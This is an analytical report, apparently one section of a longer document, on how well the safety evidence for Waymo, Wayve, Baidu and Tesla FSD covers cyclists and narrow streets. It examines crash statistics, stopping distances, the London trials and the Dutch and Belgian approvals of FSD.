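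Insurance claims provide a partial check on whether newer cars explain Waymo's safety record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that used claims rather than police records. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. Better brakes and warning systems in newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The summary doesn't separate claims by cyclists from the rest.

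### Checks that don't depend on Waymo's mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crashes per mile, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 by every company that reports to NHTSA. If one type of crash has fallen by more than crashes overall, it should make up a smaller share of the total. The paper finds that its results agree in direction with those of Waymo's studies. This method can't establish whether driverless cars crash less often, because a fleet with a favorable mix of crashes could still have a high crash rate.

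The same idea can be used to check Waymo's newest figures. Cyclist crashes make up about 6.4% of injury crashes in the human benchmark and 4.9% of Waymo's (nine of roughly 182). The shares are 4.2% and 4.4% for motorcycles, and 9.1% and 3.8% for pedestrians. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is therefore about as large with cyclists and motorcyclists as it is overall, and looks larger with pedestrians.

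That is mildly reassuring, since a serious weakness in detecting two-wheelers should have increased their share. But with only nine cyclist crashes, the true share could be from about 2% to 9%. The comparison also depends on which other crashes are included. Almost half of Waymo's injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Without those, cyclist crashes make up 9.6% of Waymo's total and 7.6% of the benchmark's.

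*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), by Chen and Shladover, compared crash rates in San Francisco for Uber's human drivers, supervised test cars and the driverless fleets of Waymo and Cruise. Cruise had a higher rate than Waymo, so one company's record can't be used to judge another's. Because the study put collisions with bicycles and scooters in the same category as collisions between cars, its crash types can't provide a separate rate for cyclists or scooter riders.

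### Why the rates may not hold in denser cities

The best evidence that Waymo copes with busier streets comes from comparing its American cities. These are injury crashes of all types per million miles, from Waymo:

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
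| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only about 20% higher in San Francisco. If crowded streets were a severe problem for Waymo's cars, their San Francisco rate should be much higher. Differences in how often people report crashes may explain part of the gap between the human rates, but the human benchmark for serious-injury crashes, which are less likely to go unreported, is also much higher in San Francisco.

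Still, San Francisco is far from the densest traffic in the world, and most of these crashes involve only cars. ONCE, the Chinese dataset, has about 20 times as many cyclists per scan as Waymo's American data. The rate of cyclist crashes depends on both the amount of contact and the risk each time:

cyclist crashes per mile = encounters with cyclists per mile × crashes per encounter

With 20 times as many encounters per mile, human drivers and robotaxis would both have 20 times as many crashes if the risk per encounter stayed the same, and Waymo's relative advantage would remain 86%. But the risk per encounter may change by different amounts for robotaxis and human drivers. Half-hidden riders could make encounters riskier for a robotaxi, while human drivers in a cycling city may be more used to bicycles than drivers in Phoenix. If the robotaxi's risk per encounter tripled and the human drivers'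 risk halved, Waymo's rate would rise from 14% of the human rate to 84%. These multiples are invented, but the American data can't rule them out.

Waymo has also mapped its American cities in detail, and its detectors have presumably trained on years of local recordings. Its crash record is therefore more like an in-domain score than a zero-shot score in the transfer experiments. The record is good evidence of how its cars perform after long preparation in a city, but weaker evidence of how they will perform in their first months in London or Munich, where Waymo plans to launch. The totals also combine many versions of the software and hardware, so they don't show how any one version performs.

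Driverless fleets in China could provide a more relevant test, since companies such as Baidu run robotaxis in cities with many more two-wheelers. Calculating a comparable rate would require the number of driverless miles and of injured cyclists and scooter riders, along with a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets. The reports behind Waymo's figures do not cover these fleets, because NHTSA's reporting rules apply only to American roads.

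### Why crash counts can't isolate perception

A low crash rate doesn't prove that the detector finds nearly every rider. A car can make up for a mediocre detector by driving slowly and leaving plenty of room, and cyclists can avoid a car that hasn't noticed them. If a detector loses a nearby cyclist for a full second in one encounter out of 10,000, and one in 100 of those misses ends in an injury, there is one injury per million encounters. Halving the misses would halve the injuries, but leaving more room could do the same, and the crash count wouldn't show which had changed.

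A crash table would record the Zoox collision, for example, as one minor injury to an e-scooter rider. The perception fault was serious enough for a recall, but it did not add to the count because the car happened not to touch the rider when it moved off. For the Tempe crash, a table would record one death but not the 5.6 seconds during which the system was tracking the woman.

Waymo publishes the report number of each crash it counts, so outside researchers can look up all nine cyclist cases. The reports briefly describe each collision but don't include the sensor logs needed to work out when the detector first found the cyclist.

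## Narrow streets as a test: sight lines, passing and the London trials

Narrow streets test several of a self-driving car's abilities much more than wide roads do. When parked vans line the street, any of them can hide someone, as a truck hid the cyclist whom a Waymo car hit in San Francisco in February 2024. The car also has little room on either side, has to work out with oncoming drivers who goes first, and may have cyclists riding past on both sides when it stops.

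### How far a car can see past parked vans

Suppose a car is driving past a row of parked vans, and a cyclist is about to ride out of an alley just beyond the last one. How much of the alley the car's sensor can cover depends on these distances:

- *a* is the sideways distance from the sensor to the row of vans.
- *D* is the distance ahead from the sensor to the line along which the cyclist will cross the road.
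- *g* is the distance from the last van's corner to that line.

The edge of the view is a straight line from the sensor past the van's corner. It moves *a* metres sideways over the first *D* − *g* metres, so over the last *g* metres it moves sideways by a further

view into the alley = a · g / (D − g)

With the cyclist's path 1 metre past the last van, the formula gives:

| Sensor's distance from the vans | View at 20 m | View at 10 m | View at 5 m |
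|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m (narrow street) | 0.08 m | 0.17 m | 0.38 m |
| 4 m (wide street) | 0.21 m | 0.44 m | 1.00 m |

A bicycle is about 1.8 metres long, so at 10 metres the car on the narrow street can see only the front edge of a tyre, and a detector is unlikely to recognise a cyclist from that. Clearing the parking space nearest the alley would help far more than widening the road. Even on the narrow street, if the last van were 6 metres from the cyclist's path instead of 1, the view at 10 metres would be 2.25 metres.

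The time left to react depends on how both the car and the cyclist move. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide, with its sensor in the middle of the roof and 2 metres behind the front bumper, is driving at 30 km/h. The cyclist rides out at 15 km/h without looking, on course to hit it. The bicycle's front wheel comes into view 0.25 seconds before the collision on the narrow street and 0.85 seconds before it on the wide street. Almost all of the extra time comes from the extra 2.5 metres of open road the cyclist has to cross, because the sensor's view reaches about equally far into the alley in both cases when the wheel appears.

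Better sensors and detectors can do little about this. A sensor on the front corner furthest from the vans would have a view of 35 cm when the roof sensor has 17 cm, but the cyclist covers the difference in 0.04 seconds. A Waymo product director quoted in The Straits Times' *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London* said the company's system can detect tiny movements that indicate a pedestrian is about to step into the road. That could be very useful for someone at the kerb, but it can't help with someone behind a van. The car has to allow for riders it hasn't detected, so this is mostly a test of planning.

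The example is harsher than most real cases because most cyclists slow down at a blind exit. A roof sensor can also see over many ordinary cars, though not over vans.

### Why driving slowly helps, up to a point

A car's stopping distance is the distance it travels before the brakes act plus the distance it needs to brake:

stopping distance = v · t + v² / (2b)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay and *b* the braking rate. With a delay of 0.5 seconds and firm braking at 6 m/s², the distances are:

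| Speed | Before braking | While braking | Total | Speed on reaching a rider who appears 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2.8 m | 2.6 m | 5.3 m | 0 |
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23 m | 45 km/h |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the last column changes abruptly. If a rider appears 10 metres in front of the bumper, a car at 30 km/h stops just in time, while one at 50 km/h hits the rider at 45 km/h. Many narrow streets in London have a 20 mph (32 km/h) limit, and at that speed the car needs about 11 metres to stop.

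The half-second delay is an assumption, and it has to cover detecting the rider, confirming the track over several frames and applying the brakes. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would need 18 metres to stop from 30 km/h, so an automated car that reacts quickly has an advantage. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², the automated car's stopping distance rises from 10 to about 13 metres.

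Turning the formula round gives the highest speed at which a car can stop within a clear distance *s*:

v = √(b²t² + 2bs) − bt

That is about 30 km/h for 10 metres, 19 km/h for 5 metres and 10 km/h for 2 metres. A car that applied this rule would slow down whenever a van blocked its view, whether or not it had detected anyone. Driving a 200-metre street at 20 km/h takes 12 seconds longer than at 30 km/h.

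Slowing down doesn't always prevent the crash. On the wide street in the alley example, the car hits the cyclist at 21 km/h if it was driving at 30 and at about 8 km/h if it was driving at 20, but stops in time if it was driving at 15. On the narrow street, the cyclist appears less than half a second before impact at any speed, so the car never begins to brake. Driving at 15 km/h instead of 30 still cuts the impact energy to a quarter, but the car can avoid the crash only by keeping further from the vans, and a narrow street may not have room for that.

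### Passing, meeting and filtering

If parked cars leave 3.5 metres of clear road, a car 2.1 metres wide with its mirrors and a cyclist with handlebars 60 cm wide can fit side by side with a total of 80 cm to spare. Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when they overtake a cyclist at up to 30 mph. Overtaking would therefore take 4.2 metres of road even if the cyclist brushed against the parked cars, so the car should stay behind. If the cyclist is coming the other way, the car may have to stop and let them squeeze past. An error of 30 cm in the cyclist's position would matter very little on a wide road, but here it is more than a third of the spare space.

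Two cars can't pass each other on this street at all. One of them has to pull into a gap between parked vehicles, and the drivers usually settle which one by slowing down, edging forward or flashing their lights. A car could avoid negotiating by waiting until the whole stretch is clear. If oncoming traffic arrives at random at a rate of *q* per second and the car needs a gap of *T* seconds, its average wait is

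wait = (e^(qT) − 1) / q − T

A car takes 10 seconds to cover about 55 metres at 20 km/h. If an oncoming vehicle or bicycle arrives every 10 seconds on average, the car waits about 7 seconds for a long enough gap. The wait rises to 35 seconds with one every 4 seconds, and to nearly 5 minutes with one every 2 seconds. Waiting for a gap works well on a quiet street, but on a busy one it can leave the car stuck with traffic building up behind it.

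Steve McNamara, who heads London's taxi association, told AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times that robotaxis tend to wait until the road is completely clear, and that in parts of London one would be "sitting there until Christmas Day". His members compete with robotaxis and he gave no measurements, but the formula suggests that any car that drove this way would have this problem. In the foreword to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the committee's chair writes that members heard about both "vehicle hesitancy" and unexpected manoeuvres that caused risk. Reducing the first can worsen the second, because a car made to accept smaller gaps will hesitate less but may force an oncoming cyclist to brake.

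Replayed recordings, like those in the Taiwanese planning tests, can't test this kind of negotiation because the recorded drivers don't react to the car. On a real street, an oncoming driver may give way if the car edges forward but not if it hesitates.

Cyclists filter past on both sides of a waiting car. A cyclist at 15 km/h passes a stationary car in just over a second, and a van close behind the car can hide the next cyclist until they are almost alongside. If the car pulls left to let an oncoming vehicle through, it may close the gap a cyclist is about to enter. The rule-based planners in the Taiwanese tests had particular trouble with riders coming alongside.

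Pedestrians add to the difficulty in London. They can legally cross the road away from a crossing in Britain, as The Independent's *Robotaxis are coming to London* points out, and they do so constantly. A system designed on the assumption that pedestrians use crossings, as Uber's was in Tempe, would be wrong on most London streets.

### The London trials

Wayve, a British company that builds an end-to-end driving system, and Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year supervised trial. The cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Wayve (2026) says passengers can travel anywhere in London except to or from the airports, and can switch to an ordinary ride before the car arrives.

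Every car has a licensed driver in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, attributes this to the legal route the companies chose. TfL licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers minicabs, so a driver must be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey. In the field's terms, these are supervised systems, even though the companies call the rides autonomous.

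Britain has had a second route since 15 May 2026, a permit for automated passenger services that allows driverless trials. The government's Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency issues the permits, but a service in London also needs TfL's consent. The companies could have applied for a permit, but none of the three prospective operators had formally done so by 15 October, according to Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026) is therefore too simple in attributing the driver's presence to regulators not yet allowing full autonomy.

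The second of the three is the Chinese technology company Baidu, which works with the taxi app Freenow and its owner, Lyft. Telecompaper's *Baidu, Lyft start testing autonomous ride-hailing platform in London* reports that they began road tests in Brent, a borough in north-west London, with safety operators in the cars. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* puts the number of cars at about 24. The partners hope to start a driverless service in 2027. Freenow's UK head said in *La société chinoise Baidu teste un robotaxi dans les rues de Londres* that London's speed bumps, narrow streets and 20 mph limits make it a particularly good testing ground.

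Waymo, the third, has also been testing in London, but its launch date has slipped. It first told reporters that it planned to carry passengers by the third quarter of 2026. In October, Davison said the aim was a fully driverless service by the end of the year. By November, LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban* reported that public use was planned for the following year.

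The ban in that title covers motorways in California, where three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November. Waymo had already recalled about 3,900 cars in June over a similar fault. The fault also matters on London's narrow streets, because roadworks can narrow a street further and change its layout overnight. LBC has also reported on a Waymo car that woke residents of a London street at 4 am after taking a dead-end route three times in a week. That looks more like a routing mistake than a detection failure.

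Wayve says London is much harder to drive in than San Francisco. Its head of business development told AFP that London has ten times as many vulnerable road users and 20 times as much road construction. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians and more than ten times as much roadwork. Neither explained how the company counted, whether per mile or per street, or which parts of the two cities it compared. It is plausible that London has more of each, but the multiples are Wayve's own claims about the difficulty of its home market.

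If the tenfold figure is right, it matters more to Waymo than to Wayve. Wayve developed its system partly on London's streets, so its performance there is closer to an in-domain score. For Waymo and Baidu, London is a target domain with left-hand traffic and British road rules, though Baidu's experience in Chinese cities may help it with crowding. If all three companies drove equally well in London, the result would be better evidence of transfer for Waymo and Baidu than for Wayve.

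Wayve's equivalent test is a city that is new to its cars. The company says its system learns from millions of hours of driving data and doesn't rely on high-definition maps or hand-written rules. If so, it could enter a new city without mapping every street first. Wayve promotes a "Global Road Trip" as a test of how well the system generalises worldwide. A long list of cities would be weak evidence of that, since a skilled safety driver can bring a car through almost any city. Takeovers per mile in each city, measured before the system trained on any local data and again afterwards, would be stronger evidence if the software and the instructions to drivers stayed the same. Narrow streets would also need separate figures, because a car can cross most cities on main roads.

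### Judging a trial with safety drivers

In a demonstration for the Associated Press, reported in The Independent, a Wayve car drove a three-mile loop in North London without any problems. It held about 30 km/h on a straight, open stretch and braked firmly once, when a traffic light changed. The drive is good evidence that the system can handle ordinary London traffic for about 15 minutes, but very weak evidence about rare mistakes, because a car that averaged one serious mistake per mile would still have a 5% chance of making none in three miles. A loop also lets the developer practise the route beforehand, and it may leave out the hardest streets.

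The Uber service is a better test because passengers choose where to go. But Uber still decides which requests to offer to the Wayve cars, and the navigation software can favour wide roads. A million miles on main roads would be little evidence of how the cars handle the alley example, so the useful figure is the distance driven on streets where two cars can't pass.

The safety driver hides more of the software's faults than the choice of route does. If each of the 15 cars drives 100 miles a day, together they cover about 550,000 miles a year. Software that would hit a cyclist once every 100,000 miles on its own would cause five or six collisions over that distance. If the drivers prevent 95% of them, the trial has a 76% chance of finishing the year without hitting a cyclist. The trial would therefore probably have a clean record even if the software were far too dangerous to drive alone.

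Even without safety drivers, 15 cars couldn't establish a crash rate for cyclists. Waymo's American benchmark for human drivers works out at about one cyclist injury crash every 4.2 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 12.5 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, which would take these cars 23 years. If the human rate in London were ten times higher, the fleet would still need more than two years.

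The safety drivers' takeovers are therefore the most informative data the trial can produce. UA.News' *Uber launches Britain's first autonomous taxi service in London*, which summarises a report in Autocar, describes one in Whitehall. A car stopped behind a vehicle parked in the middle of the road, apparently mistaking it for the end of a queue, and the safety driver had to steer round it. The car had presumably detected the parked vehicle but wrongly predicted what it would do next. On a narrow street, the same mistake could block the road, and mistaking a queue for parked vehicles would send the car into the oncoming lane to overtake it.

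A single case can't establish a takeover rate, and a rate would need careful interpretation. Drivers told to intervene early will take over many times when the car would have coped, while more relaxed drivers will let some risky situations continue. Developers can replay a takeover in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it, but they have to guess how the cyclist or oncoming driver would have reacted. Counting only takeovers also misses cases where the car waits too long, because the driver may let it wait. Delays behind parked vehicles and at narrow gaps need a separate count, as do the times cyclists had to brake or swerve.

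University of Central Florida researchers found that automated cars were in accidents five times as often in low light, such as at dawn or dusk, and twice as often when turning, according to UA.News. A full year in London will at least include dark winter evenings, which most of the public datasets lack.

The London Assembly Transport Committee, part of the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, said it was unconvinced that safety claims from American cities would necessarily hold on London's complex roads. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, replied that some of the committee's concerns don't take full account of how proven the technology is, and that Britain's approval rules are among the most comprehensive in the world. The committee's doubt is reasonable, because Waymo's American record is not enough to establish that its cars would be safe in London, let alone cars running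 Wayve's or Baidu's software. However, this lack of evidence doesn't show that the cars are dangerous.

Wright reports that the committee wants comprehensive data-sharing, but TfL's formal role ends once it has consented to a service. TfL's strategy director told the committee that TfL can't put conditions on a permit it doesn't issue. TfL's best chance to secure better evidence, in the form of records of takeovers and delays on narrow streets, is therefore before it consents.

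## Supervised driving in the Netherlands and Belgium

In the Netherlands, the owners of nearly 40,000 Teslas can already let their cars drive through streets full of cyclists, as long as they keep watching the road. London's first robotaxi trial, by comparison, has at most 15 cars. The Teslas use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, an end-to-end system that relies on eight cameras and has no lidar. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, was the first European authority to approve it, on 10 April 2026. Tesla has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

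RDW stresses that a car with FSD is not self-driving. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that they are watching the road and could take over at once, and they remain responsible for what the car does. Ordinary owners supervise the cars here, whereas professional drivers do so in London. The owners' cars cover far more distance than a small trial could, but little information about their takeovers is public.

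### The tests before approval

In June 2026, RDW set out its evidence in *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It tested the system for more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, including in busy city traffic, and made more than 1,000 test runs. It also used data from 1.8 million km driven with FSD in Europe, and compared test cars with the newest Teslas without FSD. It published no results for cyclists, and says commercial confidentiality limits what it can release.

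RDW's conclusion has also become slightly weaker. In April it called FSD safer than other driver assistance systems, and in June "at least as safe". Both times it gave the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. That reason concerns drivers' attention, so it gives little information about how well the cameras detect cyclists. Neither conclusion is a comparison with driving by hand.

Tesla's approval file, *Article 39*, is named after the EU provision that lets authorities exempt new technology from existing requirements. In it, Tesla reports that its test drivers covered 1.6 million km in Europe with FSD, including about 254,000 km in the Netherlands, without a collision "due to FSD performance".

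At the collision rates the file gives for European owners driving their Teslas by hand, cars covering the same distance as FSD on the same mix of roads would have about one collision, major or minor. A system no better than those owners would therefore have roughly a 35% chance of having none. Tesla's test drivers also covered 3.1 million km by hand, nearly twice the FSD distance, and had no collisions either.

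Tesla also repeatedly drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Copenhagen, Munich, Paris, Barcelona and Rome. The car passed a test if the safety driver didn't have to take over. It passed 7,098 of 7,108 tests of giving way at a cycle lane and 2,262 of 2,282 where the road narrowed. That is one takeover in about 710 tests at cycle lanes and one in 114 at narrow points.

However, Tesla probably counted a cycle-lane test every time the car reached a cycle lane, whether or not anyone was riding there. In one group of results, apparently from a single route, there are 32 cycle-lane tests for every motorway entry, both in rain (512 and 16) and in daytime (2,694 and 84). In another group the ratio is 30 in both conditions. If Tesla had counted only lanes with cyclists, the ratios would probably differ between conditions, because the number of cyclists varies with the weather and the hour. If a cyclist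 was present in one test in ten, and all the takeovers happened in those tests, the rate would be one takeover in 71 encounters.

Tesla's list of scenarios includes "cyclist roads" with large numbers of riders, which would be the most useful test for dense traffic, but the results table has no row for these roads.

Tesla says it did not train the system on these routes, but the company collected about 153,000 km of manual driving data in the Netherlands for training and validation. Dutch streets in general were therefore probably not new to the model, which makes the Amsterdam results closer to in-domain than zero-shot performance.

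### What 24 million kilometres can show

By June, according to RDW, nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". A count of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero, but it does put a limit on it. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of none in *n* kilometres is

P(no incidents) = e^(−λn)

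The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for λ gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 24 million km, it gives an upper limit of one relevant incident per 8 million km. The true rate could be far lower, but the data can't show that it is.

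This limit applies to whatever RDW counts as "relevant", which it doesn't define. The term evidently excludes some collisions. Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*, which carries a Reuters report, gives Tesla's own count of no collisions on motorways and three on smaller roads over 23.6 million km from 10 April to 5 June. RDW may have judged the three collisions too minor, or not the system's fault.

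Most of the distance also provides no evidence about cyclists, because it was driven on motorways, where cycling is banned. Tesla's three collisions happened in 7 million km of driving off motorways, according to EVWire, which leaves more than 16 million km on motorways. If no relevant incident happened on the smaller roads, the upper limit on the rate there is one per 2.3 million km.

The limit also covers the car and its driver together. If drivers prevent a share *c* of the incidents that the software would cause on its own, the limit for the software is

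λ = 3 / (n · (1 − c))

| What the limit covers | Distance | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Car and driver, all roads | 24 million km | One per 8 million km |
| Car and driver, off motorways | 7 million km | One per 2.3 million km |
| Software alone, off motorways, if drivers prevent 95% of incidents | 7 million km | One per 117,000 km |

The 95% is invented, because neither RDW nor Tesla has published how often Dutch drivers take over. If drivers prevented 99% instead, the limit for the software would be five times looser. RDW's wording also doesn't make clear whether FSD was on for all 24 million km or some were driven by hand in cars that have it.

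FSD's record of three collisions in 7 million km is either somewhat better or slightly worse than hand driving, depending on which collisions Tesla counted. At the rates in Tesla's approval file, European owners driving by hand would have about seven collisions over that distance if minor ones count, and about two if only major ones do. In both cases, the difference could be due to chance.

Even a separate figure for cyclists would have shown little by June. By the earlier calculation for London, a fleet must drive about 20 million km off motorways without injuring a cyclist to show that it does at least as well as the human drivers in Waymo's American benchmark. A fleet that injured cyclists at the benchmark rate would still have about a 35% chance of driving 7 million km without doing so. If Dutch owners kept driving as much as they did in the spring, they reached 20 million km around mid-September,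 so a useful count may now be possible. However, the benchmark would have to come from Dutch streets, where drivers meet many more cyclists.

RDW's newest statement doesn't include that count. NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that RDW has recorded no relevant incidents requiring its intervention since April. This is narrower than the June wording, because a crash that RDW blamed on the driver might not require action against Tesla. The statement also gives no distance, which the rule of three needs as its *n*. RDW receives monthly reports from Tesla, instead of the usual annual ones, and may know much more than it has published.

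### Seeing a cyclist and knowing the local rule

Belgium was among the countries that recognised the Dutch approval. In July 2026 Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested FSD for three days over about 400 km. The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Reuters report, describes what it found:

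- The car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h stretches tested around Brussels, averaging 44 km/h.
- It tried to overtake cyclists on streets where drivers aren't allowed to.
- It was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way before it had to.

A car that gives way to cyclists has detected them, so the illegal overtaking is unlikely to be mainly a perception failure. More plausibly, the system detected the cyclist and estimated that there was room to pass, but didn't apply the rule against passing. This is the concept shift described in the background section, where the same input calls for a different response.

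The Netherlands has cycle streets too, but Dutch law has traditionally not banned overtaking cyclists on them. The same manoeuvre can therefore be legal in Maastricht and illegal a few kilometres away in Belgium. Tests on Dutch cycle streets can't show whether a car obeys the Belgian ban, and none of the six cities with fixed test routes is in Belgium. Tesla describes the right behaviour on "cyclist roads" as to "safely overtake or yield", but overtaking a cyclist on a Belgian cycle street is illegal.

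A sign marks the entrance to the Belgian street, so the inputs differ there. But a car driving at 30 km/h is 150 metres past the sign after 18 seconds. If it catches up with a cyclist at that point, its cameras may show nothing that distinguishes the street from others. The system therefore needs a memory of the sign, a map that includes the rule, or training examples in which drivers stay behind the cyclist for the whole street.

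Tesla describes FSD as a network that imitates good human driving. If many Belgian drivers illegally overtake cyclists on cycle streets, the developer has to remove those examples from the training data, or the network may learn to do the same.

The speeding shows a similar gap between recognising signs and applying the rules. The car's screen showed that it had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50. The car may have confused two kinds of sign, though this is only a guess because the Reuters report doesn't establish the cause. In Belgium an ordinary speed-limit sign normally holds until the next junction, whereas a zone sign holds until another sign ends the zone. A system that treated a zone sign as an ordinary one would return to 50 at the first side street.

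Caution around cyclists helps less at 44 km/h than at lower speeds. If a rider appears 10 metres ahead, a car travelling at 44 km/h with the braking assumed in the section on narrow streets is still moving at about 36 km/h when it hits them, while a car travelling at 30 km/h stops in time.

Tesla answered the general complaint about speeding with a study of 708 moments in Europe when FSD was above the limit it had determined. In 98% of the cases above 25 km/h, the car was no faster than the median of the traffic around it. But a car can match the traffic and still exceed the limit, and each sample had to include another vehicle going the same way, which leaves out empty side streets. The study also excludes the fault that Johanna.be described, because a car that wrongly determines the limit to be 50 km/h and drives at 44 isn't above the limit it determined.

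Four hundred kilometres is enough to reveal a fault that occurs on most 30 km/h stretches, but far too little to measure how often rare faults occur. By the rule of three, completing the test without a collision would only rule out a rate above one per 133 km. The praise for the car's behaviour around cyclists is therefore good evidence about ordinary encounters, but hardly any evidence about rare failures, such as a half-hidden rider the car might miss once in 100,000 km. Johanna.be also has a cause to promote, although others can check the overtaking in its videos.

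A spokesman for the Flemish transport ministry, which had approved FSD in Belgium, replied that it is a learning system that adapts over time, and that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible". A driver can hold back behind a cyclist, but one who trusts a screen showing 50 in a 30 km/h zone has less reason to brake, so the error also weakens the supervision that is supposed to catch it.

Since the test, Tesla has lowered the maximum by which drivers can set the system to exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. The car could then go up to 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, or 55 km/h if it still registered the limit as 50 km/h. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* adds that drivers now have to confirm separately any speed above the displayed limit, and that RDW found no negative effects in its own tests of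 the update. Neither report mentions a change to how the car handles cycle streets.

### Tesla's crash figures

Tesla's evidence that FSD prevents crashes comes mostly from North America, where owners drove about 1.9 billion miles with it in 2025. Part of the dispute over Tesla's crash figures is about which drivers to compare them with. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives Tesla's newest claim as one major collision per 6.0 million miles with FSD and one per 0.66 million for the average American driver, a ratio of nine. Manually driven Teslas with automatic emergency braking and similar features switched on have one per 2.0 million miles, which reduces the ratio to three. Nobody has independently audited the numbers.

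The approval file allows a closer comparison, because it separates types of road. These are major collisions per million miles:

| | Main streets in towns | Local streets |
|---|---|---|
| FSD, North America | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| By hand, older Teslas without active safety features, North America | 1.48 | 2.06 |
| By hand, with active safety features, North America | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| By hand, with active safety features, Europe | 0.45 | 0.62 |

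FSD's headline advantage on local streets depends heavily on the baseline. It is 71% against the older cars, 40% against modern ones and 4% against modern ones in Europe. The last figure compares FSD with cars on a different continent, so it doesn't rule out a benefit on European streets, where FSD's own rate might also be lower.

The mix of roads also affects the comparison. FSD users drove 63% of their miles on motorways, compared with 46% for people driving modern Teslas manually. Across all roads, the manual drivers had 2.5 times as many major collisions per mile as the FSD users. With the same mix of roads, they would have had 2.0 times as many.

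Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its comparisons don't establish cause. Owners choose when to switch FSD on, so if they drive by hand in the most crowded streets, the hardest kilometres count against manual driving. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact.

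Tesla's two collision categories may also miss crashes that badly injure a cyclist. Its example of a severe collision is one in which an airbag deploys, and its example of a milder one is an impact that nearly triggers an airbag. A 2,000 kg car that hits a cyclist at 30 km/h slows by only about 1.3 km/h if the rider and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, which is far too little to endanger the people in the car. None of the collision rates in the file has a separate figure for cyclists.

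Tesla gave RDW self-published safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading marketing, according to a Reuters report cited in NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*. RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had relied partly on Tesla's data but had also tested independently, according to NL Times' *Dutch regulator rejects claims Tesla misled regulators on self-driving safety data*.

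RDW's own comparison strengthens its defence because it used the newest Teslas without FSD as the baseline, which avoids flattering FSD by contrast with old cars. RDW also says its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. But without published results, outsiders can't check whether the comparison accounted for traffic density or included enough city driving. RDW also says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which limits how far 1.9 billion North American miles can support a European approval.

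The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, has opposed a wider approval on these grounds. In June, ETSC wrote to transport ministers that no public evidence supported RDW's claim of a positive contribution to road safety. It said independent research had found no benefit from such assistance beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. Tesla tries to show that benefit through its comparison with its own modern cars, so the disagreement is about whether figures from drivers who chose when to use FSD can establish it. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* (2026) reports that ETSC wants countries to wait for real-world safety evidence from Dutch roads. That request is reasonable because the cars are already producing the data.

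### The European vote

The Netherlands has applied to have its approval extended to the whole EU. A committee of member states is due to discuss this on 15 December 2026. The agenda allows for a vote, but it can still be postponed. Approval requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026) calculates that the 12 countries that already allow the system represent 28.6% of the population. Adding Germany, which supports an EU approval, would raise that to 47.1%.

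France would add another 15.3%, but TechCentral.ie reports that France won't authorise the system in its current form. Tesla Mag says the French government has not made its position public. Sweden's transport administration objected to any approval that let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit, and the new maximum of 10% only partly meets that objection.

The Danish road authority says the Dutch approval will lapse after six months if the EU rejects the application. Every national approval based on the Dutch one, including Belgium's, would then end too.
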